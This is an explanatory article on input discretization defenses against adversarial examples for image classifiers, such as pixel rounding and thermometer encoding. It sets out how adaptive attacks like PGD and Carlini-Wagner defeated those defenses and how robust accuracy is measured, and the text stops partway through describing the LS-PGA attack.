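# Input discretization as a defense against adversarial examples, and how it was broken

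## Adversarial examples and how attacks are measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Input discretization is a defense that makes an image classifier's inputs coarser, for instance by rounding each pixel to one of a few levels. Researchers proposed several discretization defenses in 2017 and 2018 and reported that standard attacks mostly failed against them. Other researchers then designed attacks for each defense, and most of the protection disappeared. The dispute is about how attackers search for adversarial examples and how researchers count the results.

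Let x be an image, c(x) the label a classifier gives it and c\*(x) its true label. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call x′ an adversarial example if x′ is close to x and c(x′) ≠ c\*(x). An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder. The change can be very small. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made the image classifier Inception v3 mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

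Most of the experiments use four public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and even a simple network labels about 99% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel color images in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. ImageNet contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Robustness is far harder to achieve on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and far harder again on ImageNet, so a robustness figure for one collection is a poor guide to robustness on another.

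### How large a change is

A digital image usually stores each color value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image is then a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, and a perturbation δ = x′ − x is another such list. Three distances are in common use for its size:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. A limit on it lets the attacker touch every pixel, but none of them by much.
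- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the δᵢ². It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount.

Turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 under the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 has an ℓ∞ size of 0.031, an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ0 size of 1,024 pixels. Some papers, including the one by Athalye and colleagues, give ℓ2 as a root mean square over the image, which makes the size of the same shift 0.031. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these distances perfectly measures what people see as similar.

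The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is ε = 0.031 in ℓ∞, or about 8 of the 256 levels of an 8-bit pixel, so an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything between about 112 and 128. Papers write this budget as 0.031, 8/256, 8/255 or 8. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, marks entries that use 0.031 because it equals 7.9/255, slightly less than 8/255. The usual budget on MNIST is about 0.3, ten times as large, because nearly every pixel is black or white and people can still read the digit after a change of that size.

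In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed an explanation for why changing each value by at most 8 levels can be enough to fool a classifier. They started with a single linear unit with weights w, whose output on an image perturbed by δ is w·x + w·δ. If the attacker sets every δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ, each term of w·δ is positive and the output rises by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. This increase grows with n even though no input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 0.031, or 8 levels out of 255, the increase is about 95m. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

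They also pointed out that an 8-bit image already discards everything finer than 1/255, and that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the precision of its input. Deliberately coarsening the input applies the same reasoning to larger perturbations.

### Three attacks that follow the gradient

A classifier's loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ assigns a low probability to the true label y of an image x. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. For CIFAR-10, this gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one color value rises. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all of them in one backward pass. When these numbers are zero or misleading,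 the attacks below stall even though adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

FGSM moves every value by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss, then clips the result to the valid pixel range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that this one step cut an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. FGSM is exact for a linear model, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one large step in the initial direction can miss adversarial examples within the budget.

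Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each of them:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The attacker starts from a random point within the budget, moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, and applies the projection Π, which brings any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. Then the cycle repeats. On CIFAR-10 Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8. A value that starts at 120 and moves up seven times in a row would reach 134, but the projection holds it at 128. (The name says descent although the attack climbs the loss; it descends on the loss with its sign reversed.)

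Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points around the same image and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This evidence comes from ordinary networks, which take continuous pixel values and have usable gradients, so it does not necessarily apply to a network whose input is rounded first. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, still defaults to a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.007, but now takes 100 steps.

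The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label t:

$$\text{minimize } \|\delta\| + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the network's raw score before it is converted to a probability. The function f is positive while some other class has a higher logit than t, and it falls to zero once t's logit equals the highest of the others. The constant κ sets the margin by which t's logit must exceed the rest. With κ = 0 any margin is enough, and larger values produce more confident misclassifications. The constant c sets how much the attack favors success over a small distortion. If c is too small, the image hardly changes, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than it needs. Carlini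 and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that works. In their comparison of variants, they use 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. The search makes the attack much slower than PGD.

The optimization treats pixels as continuous, so the attacker must round its result to the 256 levels of a real image. Carlini and Wagner found that this rounding made the adversarial examples slightly worse, but that adjusting one pixel at a time always restored the quality where needed. So the discretization in every stored image doesn't stop an attacker who accounts for it, although this discretization is very fine.

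### Robust accuracy and average distortion

For an attack with a fixed budget ε, such as PGD, the natural measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and ε. Images that it mislabels without any attack also count as failures. For an attack that looks for the smallest distortion, such as Carlini-Wagner, researchers tend to report how often the attack succeeded and the average size of the successful perturbations.

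Average distortion does not determine robust accuracy. If two images have their nearest adversarial examples at ℓ∞ distances of 0.01 and 0.09, the average is 0.05, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 is 50%, because only the first image has an adversarial example within that distance. If both distances are 0.05, the average is the same, but robust accuracy is 100%.

Averaging distortion over successes alone can also make a weaker attack look better, because the difficult images on which it fails are left out of the average. On the hardest target class in Carlini and Wagner's MNIST comparison, the version of f built on logits succeeded every time, with an average ℓ2 distortion of 6.03. A version that used probabilities instead succeeded on only 18% of attempts, but its average distortion was lower, at 2.93. A defense that stops an attack on some images can skew the average in the same way, so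 a distortion figure should be reported with its success rate.

Both measures describe how a classifier performs against one particular attack. Carlini and Wagner point out that an attack can only establish an upper bound on robustness; a lower bound needs a proof. If a classifier still labels 50% of the images correctly under PGD, its true robust accuracy at that budget is at most 50%, and a better attack may show that it is much lower. Athalye and colleagues recommend running several attacks and counting an image as robust only if it survives all of them.

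### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. If the defense makes random choices at test time, the attacker knows their distribution but not the outcomes in advance. The term "white-box" describes only what the attacker has available, so a white-box test is not necessarily the hardest one possible.

A static attack ignores the defense, as when PGD is run on the bare classifier and the defense is switched on only afterwards. An adaptive attack is designed for a specific defense after every detail of that defense has been fixed. An attacker with all the weights can still run a poor attack, and several discretization defenses looked strong against such attacks. The same thing had happened shortly before with defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier copy. In its evaluation, defensive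 distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks then succeeded on 100% of the images.

A transfer attack makes adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another. It works because different networks tend to make the same mistakes, and it needs no gradient from the target. It is normally weaker than a direct attack. Mądry and colleagues hardened a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on clean images. Seven steps of PGD on the network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. Examples made on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, and examples made on an unhardened copy reduced it only to 86.0%.

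### Adversarial training and its baseline

The hardening in that experiment was adversarial training, which is the defense that discretization had to beat. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average (the outer minimum). Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates the maximum by running PGD on every batch of training images, then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

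The quality of the attack used in training matters a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples, and its error on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But when Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that its single step produces and had no robustness to PGD.

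Trained with seven-step PGD, their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. At a budget of 8 levels, its accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. Athalye and colleagues also attacked this defense but could not reduce its accuracy below the claimed level, which they report as 47% in one place and 50% in another. In 2018, a new defense therefore had to beat a clean accuracy of about 87% and a robust accuracy of 47 to 50% at ε = 0.031.

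Later testing lowered these figures slightly. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them as two variants of PGD, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and the gradient-free Square Attack. Under AutoAttack, the network of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy, and an undefended network has 0%.

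Progress since then has come mostly from larger networks and far more training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists at ε = 8/255 and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best model reaches 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images. It comes from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which raised the record from 73.71% by adding a step to an adversarially trained network that replaces internal values near their average with the average. That step has a zero gradient wherever it flattens the values, much as rounding does, so that gain probably deserves more caution than the rest of the model's robust accuracy.

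Robust accuracy on this benchmark may have little room left to improve. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) extrapolated from networks of many sizes and predicted that it would level off near 90%. In a small trial, they estimated that people would also score about 90% on the attacked images, since roughly one in ten no longer looked like its labeled class.

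## Rounding pixel values to fewer bits

Bit-depth reduction, the simplest form of input discretization, rounds every pixel value to one of a few evenly spaced levels. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) studied it as one of several "squeezers", fixed operations that coarsen an image, and used them mainly to detect adversarial examples. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) lists bit-depth reduction alongside cropping and JPEG compression. Researchers still use it as a baseline. For example, *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) compares a 3-bit version with its own retina-inspired defenses.

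To reduce a value x between 0 and 1 to b bits, Xu and colleagues multiply it by 2^b − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2^b − 1 again:

$$T(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\left((2^b - 1)\,x\right)}{2^b - 1}$$

With 3 bits the multiplier is 7, and the possible outputs are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. A pixel stored as 120 has the value 120/255 = 0.471. Multiplying by 7 gives 3.29, which rounds to 3, so the output is 3/7 = 0.429. All stored values from 92 to 127 produce this output and form one bucket. With 1 bit there are two buckets, which meet at 0.5, so a greyscale image becomes pure black and white. The output stays on the scale from 0 to 1, so an operator can put the rounding in front of an existing network without retraining it.

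*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks and defenses, gives the rounding formula with values rounded down instead of to the nearest whole number. At 1 bit, that version would turn every pixel black unless its value was exactly 1.

Xu and colleagues reasoned that the space of possible images is much larger than recognition requires, and that the excess helps attackers find adversarial examples. People easily recognize most black-and-white pictures, and color images at 4 bits per channel are hard to tell from the originals. Rounding merges many images into one, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. At 1 bit per channel, a greyscale pixel has 2 possible values instead of 256, and a color pixel has 8 instead of about 16.8 million.

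They offered this as an intuition rather than a theory, and the number of distinct inputs is a poor guide to safety. Even at 1 bit, there are 2^784 possible MNIST images, or about 10^236. Safety depends on whether an attacker who may change each pixel by up to ε can produce an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose the pixel at 120 is again rounded to 3 bits, and the attacker has a budget of 8 levels. If the attacker lowers the pixel to 112, it stays in the same bucket, so the output is still 0.429 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 128, it crosses into the next bucket and the output jumps to 4/7 = 0.571. The attacker changed the pixel by only 0.031, but the classifier's input changes by 1/7 = 0.143, 4.6 times as much.

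An attacker can push a pixel value across a rounding boundary if the value lies within ε of it. At b bits there are 2^b − 1 boundaries, so if pixel values are uniform between 0 and 1, the share within reach is (2^b − 1) · 2ε, as long as the ranges within ε of neighboring boundaries do not overlap. At 5 bits and ε = 0.031 they do overlap, and the attacker can push every value across a boundary because none is more than about 0.016 away from one.

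Using more bits therefore puts more values within the attacker's reach, while using fewer costs clean accuracy. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured this cost on CIFAR-10, first for a network trained on ordinary images and then for the same network retrained on rounded ones. They did not test 2 bits. Here are their clean accuracies beside the arithmetic for ε = 0.031:

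| Bits | Size of one step | Step ÷ ε | Share of values within reach of a boundary | Clean accuracy, original network | Clean accuracy, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 32 | 6% | 38.3% | 80.4% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 10.8 | 19% | – | – |
| 3 | 0.143 | 4.6 | 43% | 83.7% | 92.3% |
| 4 | 0.067 | 2.2 | 93% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 1.04 | 100% | 94.4% | 94.8% |

Without rounding, the network's accuracy was 95.0%. Rounding to 4 bits lowers it by only a couple of points, but the attacker can change nearly every rounded value. At 1 bit the attacker can change only 6% of them, but the original network misclassifies most clean images, and even the retrained one loses almost 15 points of accuracy.

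An attack that can push only a small share of pixel values across a rounding boundary doesn't necessarily have a small effect, because each crossing changes the value by more when the levels are farther apart. Without rounding, an attack raises the output of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit by εmn, for n inputs with weights of average size m. With rounding to b bits, a share (2^b − 1)ε of the inputs crosses a boundary in the harmful direction, and each of them changes by 1/(2^b − 1). The average change per input is still ε, so the output still rises by about εmn on average, whatever the number of bits.

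This calculation assumes that pixel values are uniformly distributed and independent of the weights, and it applies to a linear unit, not a deep network. Still, it suggests that rounding helps mainly when pixel values lie far from the rounding boundaries, and does little for images whose values are spread across the scale.

When pixel values lie right at a rounding boundary, rounding helps the attacker. In an extreme example from Xu and colleagues, every pixel of an image is near 0.5, so it looks plain grey. By setting each pixel to either 0.49 or 0.51, an attacker can make 1-bit rounding turn this image into any black-and-white picture. The two greys differ by 0.02, which is less than the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but the rounded pixels differ by 1. The example is a grey square rather than a slightly altered photograph, and Xu and colleagues say their detector would easily catch it, but because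 of this kind of attack they do not propose a squeezer as a defense on its own. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, got past rounding alone on every real image they attacked, at 1 bit on MNIST and 3 bits on CIFAR-10, although they needed larger distortions than without rounding.

### Why MNIST is the favorable case

Most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white, so they lie far from the cutoff at 0.5. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) puts about 82% of them near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly between 0.1 and 0.9. At the usual MNIST budget of 0.3, an attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8. About 7.5% of pixels fall in that range, or 59 of the 784 in an image, compared with 60% if pixel values were uniform. Chen and colleagues report a similar number, 47 pixels in the median image, but don't state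 the budget they used.

Rounding also lowers clean accuracy very little on MNIST. In Chen and colleagues' tests, reducing pixels to 1 bit lowered it from 99.17% to 98.76% without retraining. CIFAR-10 has a more continuous spread of pixel values, as *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) points out, so many pixels will lie close to a rounding boundary wherever the boundaries are placed.

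Networks trained adversarially on MNIST seem to learn much the same method. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) cites evidence that they learn filters that act as thresholds. Its experiments replaced the first layer of a simple network with a fixed thresholding layer of two channels, one ignoring values up to ε and the other ignoring values up to 1 − ε. With no other change to the architecture or training, the network came close to the best robustness then known at ε = 0.1. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) calls an adversarially trained network "not much better than simple input binarization". Good results on MNIST are therefore weak evidence that a defense will work on photographs.

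Even on MNIST, 1-bit rounding can erase changes that turn one digit into another, a flaw that robust accuracy doesn't measure. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 0.5 to a fully black or white pixel. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives examples of altered digits that people label differently from the originals. After rounding, each altered image is identical to its original, so the network confidently gives it the original's label.

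### Results against attacks that ignored the rounding

To measure how well squeezers work, Xu and colleagues took the first 100 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They attacked the undefended network, then rounded the adversarial images and counted how many the network labelled correctly. The attacker had full access to the network, but the attacks were static, meaning they did not account for the rounding.

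Three of the eleven attacks were untargeted: FGSM; the basic iterative method (BIM), a forerunner of PGD without the random start; and DeepFool, which looks for a small ℓ2 change. The other eight came from running four targeted attacks with two different target classes each. The four were JSMA, which alters only a few pixels, and the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. MNIST has no DeepFool results and ImageNet has no JSMA results. The accuracies under attack below are averages over the remaining attacks, and the clean accuracies come from the ordinary test images.

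| Images and rounding | Under attack, no rounding | Under attack, rounded | Clean, no rounding | Clean, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 bit | 13.00% | 62.70% | 99.43% | 99.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 bits | 2.27% | 20.55% | 94.84% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 2.27% | 44.82% | 94.84% | 93.11% |
| ImageNet, 5 bits | 2.78% | 30.56% | 69.70% | 69.40% |
| ImageNet, 4 bits | 2.78% | 52.11% | 69.70% | 68.00% |

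These are large gains for an operation that takes almost no computation. But an average over attacks overstates the protection, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. On CIFAR-10 at 4 bits, accuracy rose from 0% to between 69% and 74% against the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, and from 0% to 84% against the ℓ2 version. Against FGSM it rose only from 15% to 21%. If an image counts as robust only when the model classifies it correctly under every attack, robust accuracy can't exceed 21%, even leaving out the ℓ0 attacks. FGSM's average ℓ∞ change was 0.016, about half the usual budget of 0.031. Adversarial training kept accuracy at 47 to 50% under the full budget, with attacks aimed at the defended network itself.

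FGSM is a cruder attack than Carlini-Wagner but survives rounding better, because it always uses its full distortion budget, which is often more than it needs to change the label. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes distortion, so its images tend to lie only slightly past the point where the label changes. On CIFAR-10, the largest change its ℓ∞ version made to any value in an image averaged 0.012 to 0.014, whereas 4-bit rounding can shift a value by up to 0.033. If pixel values are uniformly distributed, a change of 0.013 moves only about one value in five across a rounding boundary. Rounding enlarges those changes about fivefold and erases the rest. The classifier therefore receives a rough version of a finely tuned pattern, and an image that was barely misclassified can easily return to its true class.

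Xu and colleagues suspect that FGSM and BIM are harder to counter because they make larger changes. Their measurements support this for FGSM but not for BIM. On CIFAR-10, BIM's average change was smaller than that of the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack in both ℓ∞ (0.008) and ℓ2, yet rounding to 4 bits restored accuracy to only 29% against BIM. How an attack changes the image may matter more than how much it changes it. BIM pushes the image further from its true label at every step, while the Carlini-Wagner objective does not reward going further once the target class leads by the required margin.

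Much of the measured gain from rounding may come from disturbing a fragile adversarial image, which random noise can do as well, and not from the smaller number of levels. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tuned PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks to make the smallest possible changes, then disturbed the resulting images in many ways, some random and some deterministic. Every method recovered a substantial share of the correct labels, and each worked best at about the same amount of ℓ2 distortion.

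On MNIST, 1-bit rounding stopped the attack whose changes were too small to push pixels across the cutoff, but not the attack whose changes were large enough. Under the ℓ∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.25 to 0.28, too little to flip a black or white pixel, and rounding raised accuracy from 0% to 100%. The ℓ0 version changes a few pixels almost completely from black to white or back, and accuracy stayed at 0%.

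Xu and colleagues also ran PGD on all 10,000 MNIST test images, again without adapting the attack to the rounding. At ε = 0.4, accuracy was 14.84% for a network adversarially trained at ε = 0.3, 87.60% for an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding, and 94.21% for the two defenses combined. Xu and colleagues did not consider their results on color images good enough for a stand-alone defense, even against an attacker who never adapts.

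### Stronger claims for 2-bit inputs

In *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) trained their networks on rounded images from the start and recommended rounding to 2 bits. At 2 bits, their formula divides the 256 levels of a pixel into four equal buckets and replaces each value with roughly the middle of its bucket (32, 96, 160 or 224). Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82% at 2 bits, 86.6% at 3, 87.1% at 4 and 88.9% at the full 8.

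Without adversarial training, the 2-bit network kept about 79% accuracy under attack at budgets of both 8/255 and 16/255. With adversarial training, it reached 82.7% at both budgets. An adversarially trained network with 8-bit inputs scored 62.2% at 8/255 and 53.6% at 16/255.

Panda and colleagues measured the 79% using only FGSM, a single-step attack. If it were true robust accuracy, a small network that had never trained on an adversarial example would beat the best model on RobustBench, which has 75.28% at 8/255. They call the test white-box because the attacker knows about the rounding, but they don't explain how they obtained a useful gradient through a rounding step. Their adversarial training also used a single-step attack, preceded by a small random step. They concede that robustness against stronger multi-step attacks requires adversarial training.

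The figures give another reason for doubt. Doubling the attacker's budget from 8 to 16 levels should double the number of values it can push across a boundary, yet accuracy went from 79.1% to 79.3%, then dropped to 39.6% at 32 levels. This would make sense if the attack started from images that were already rounded. Every value would then lie in the middle of its bucket, about 32 levels from the nearest boundary, and rounding would undo any smaller change.

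The MNIST results are consistent with this explanation. The 2-bit network scored 97.4% at ε = 0.1, or about 26 levels, and 35.4% at ε = 0.2, or 51 levels. Most pixels in an original MNIST image are black and have to change by 64 levels to leave their bucket, so they should have been safe at both budgets. If this explanation is right, the test left out the pixels that matter most. A real attacker starts from the original photograph. If its pixel values are uniformly distributed, about 19% of its pixels lie within 8 levels of a bucket boundary and 38% within 16.

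## Encoding each pixel as a binary vector

After rounding, each color value is still a single number, and a brighter level still gives the network a proportionally larger input. *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, ICLR 2018) replaced each value with a list of zeros and ones so that the network could learn a separate response to every level. According to its abstract, the defense raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.00% to 79.16% without lowering accuracy on ordinary images.

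### Why small changes add up

The defense grew out of the linearity hypothesis, an earlier explanation of adversarial examples by Ian Goodfellow, one of the defense's four authors. In a linear unit with n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. If the signs of the changes were random, most of their effects would cancel, and for weights of similar size the total would typically be about εm√n. That is 55 times smaller for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 518 times smaller for a 299-by-299 color image. A classifier can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on a perturbation of the same size chosen to match the signs of its weights.

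Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary images to 99% on images that FGSM had changed by ε = 0.25. They also trained a deep network on images with each pixel randomly moved up or down by ε, but this barely helped. The network still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

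Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are nearly linear because their designers want them to be easy to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. More nonlinear units resist adversarial examples better, but the 2017 workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* describes them as difficult to train and less accurate on clean images. Buckman and colleagues therefore kept the usual units and put a very nonlinear step in front of the network.

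Researchers still dispute the linearity hypothesis. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), the first explanation for adversarial examples was the opposite, that extreme nonlinearity left small pockets of misclassified inputs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) divided networks into the regions on which they are exactly linear. An image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and the networks were more nonlinear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper treats this as a refutation, but a function can change slope many times and still rise steadily enough for one gradient step to work. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that one gradient step does work on fully connected networks with random weights, though trained networks may differ. Thermometer encoding could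 protect a classifier even if the hypothesis were wrong, so the case for the encoding depends mainly on the experiments.

### One-hot and thermometer codes

Both codes first divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal buckets. The bucket of a pixel value x is the smallest index j for which x ≤ j/K. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* has "largest" instead of "smallest", which would put every pixel in bucket K because no value exceeds 1. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) repeats the error, but its worked example correctly puts 0.72 in bucket 8 when there are ten levels.

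A one-hot code has K entries, all of them zero except for a one at the position of the bucket. A thermometer code has a one for every boundary that the pixel value exceeds:

$$\tau(x)_j = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > j/K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad j = 1, \dots, K$$

With ten levels, the three values that Buckman and colleagues use as examples become:

| Pixel value | Bucket | Rounded value | One-hot code | Thermometer code |
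|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 2 | 0.15 | 0100000000 | 1000000000 |
| 0.66 | 7 | 0.65 | 0000001000 | 1111110000 |
| 0.92 | 10 | 0.95 | 0000000001 | 1111111110 |

In this version, from Athalye and colleagues, brighter pixels have more ones. The original swaps every zero and one in the thermometer code, so 0.66 becomes 0000001111. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* puts the ones at the end, and their number equals the bucket's index. The choice makes no difference to the defense, because the first layer can compensate by changing the order or sign of its weights and adding a constant.

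Thermometer codes preserve the order of the levels, which one-hot codes discard. Any two different one-hot codes differ in two positions, so they are √2 apart, and the code for 0.66 is as far from the code for 0.72 as from the code for 0.13. Thermometer codes differ in one position for every bucket boundary between the two values. One boundary separates 0.66 from 0.72, so their thermometer codes are 1 apart. Five boundaries separate 0.66 from 0.13, so those codes are √5 apart. Thermometer codes keep the order only to the precision of a bucket, so 0.61 and 0.69 share a code even though they are farther apart than 0.69 and 0.71, which have different codes.

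### What the first layer learns

A network's first layer computes weighted sums of its inputs. An ordinary pixel value x contributes wx to such a sum, so changing x by ε changes the contribution by wε, whatever the value of x. In a one-hot code, only one entry is 1, so the pixel contributes the weight of that entry. Each bucket has its own weight, which training can set separately. With a thermometer code, a pixel in bucket j contributes w₁ + w₂ + … + wⱼ₋₁, so each weight is the amount the contribution changes when the pixel crosses the boundary between two adjacent buckets.

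With either the one-hot or the thermometer code, a layer can learn any response to each level, though it may need to add a constant separately. But training adjusts the weights differently. With ten levels, training on a pixel at 0.66 adjusts only one weight of the one-hot code, which has no effect on the response at 0.72. With the thermometer code, the same pixel adjusts w₁ to w₆, all of which also contribute to the response at 0.72.

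If all the thermometer weights are equal, the response rises evenly from level to level, as it does with rounded pixels. The encoding also lets the network make some steps large and others close to zero, and an attacker gains nothing by pushing a pixel across a boundary where the step is zero. Adversarial training on MNIST seems to have produced such steps. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* plots the learned response to a pixel, and changes of up to 0.3 from pure black or pure white hardly affect it. Photographs use the whole range of values, so a network that flattened every step would lose the content of the image.

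Encoding changes the network even when it discards no information. Rounding to 256 levels leaves an 8-bit image unchanged, but encoding those levels still gives the network a separate weight for each one. Buckman and colleagues had some reason to expect that a network could learn from such inputs, because PixelRNN, a model that generates images pixel by pixel, had worked well with one-hot codes for 256 values.

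Most of the experiments used 16 levels, which turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image into 49,152 bits. Only the first layer has to grow, and this increases the number of weights in the network by just 0.08%, so the extra capacity is unlikely to explain any gain in robustness.

Chen and colleagues describe thermometer encoding as essentially rounding, with a "fancier encoding" meant to break gradient descent. Buckman and colleagues said the aim was instead to break linearity. The comparison with rounding is fair in that encoding merges exactly the same images as rounding to the same levels, since two images whose pixels all fall in the same buckets get the same code. If encoding protects better than rounding, the reason must be how the network responds to the encoded levels.

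### Two attacks on encoded images

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, but backpropagation can't compute it through the encoding. The workshop version of *Thermometer Encoding* therefore introduces two attacks that work on the codes. The network after the encoding is ordinary, so backpropagation can still compute how the loss changes with each bit. The attacks use this gradient to choose a bucket for each pixel from those that contain a value within ε of the original.

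With 16 levels and ε = 0.031, a pixel stored as 120, or 0.471, lies in bucket 8, which runs from 0.4375 to 0.5. The attacker can move it anywhere between 0.440 and 0.502, so it can also reach bucket 9, which changes bit 8 from 0 to 1. No pixel can reach more than two buckets at this ε, because a bucket is 0.0625 wide and the allowed range is only 0.062. If pixel values are uniformly distributed, the attacker can move about 93% of them into a second bucket, and the rest must stay in their own.

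Discrete gradient ascent (DGA) always keeps each pixel in a single bucket:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount of at most ε and encode the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the bits.
3. For each permitted bucket, estimate how much the loss would rise if the pixel moved there, by multiplying the change in each bit by that bit's gradient and adding up the products.
4. Move every pixel to the bucket with the highest estimate, and return to step 2.

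In the example, the estimated gain from bucket 9 over bucket 8 is the gradient at bit 8, so the pixel goes to bucket 9 if this gradient is positive and to bucket 8 if it is negative. (The formula in the workshop version subtracts the codes in the opposite order, which would select the bucket that lowers the loss most.) DGA is crude because a pixel moves a whole level even when its gradient is tiny, and thousands of pixels can move at once based on estimates that treat each pixel separately.

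Logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA) lets a pixel be a blend of several buckets while the search is under way, and it picks one only at the end:

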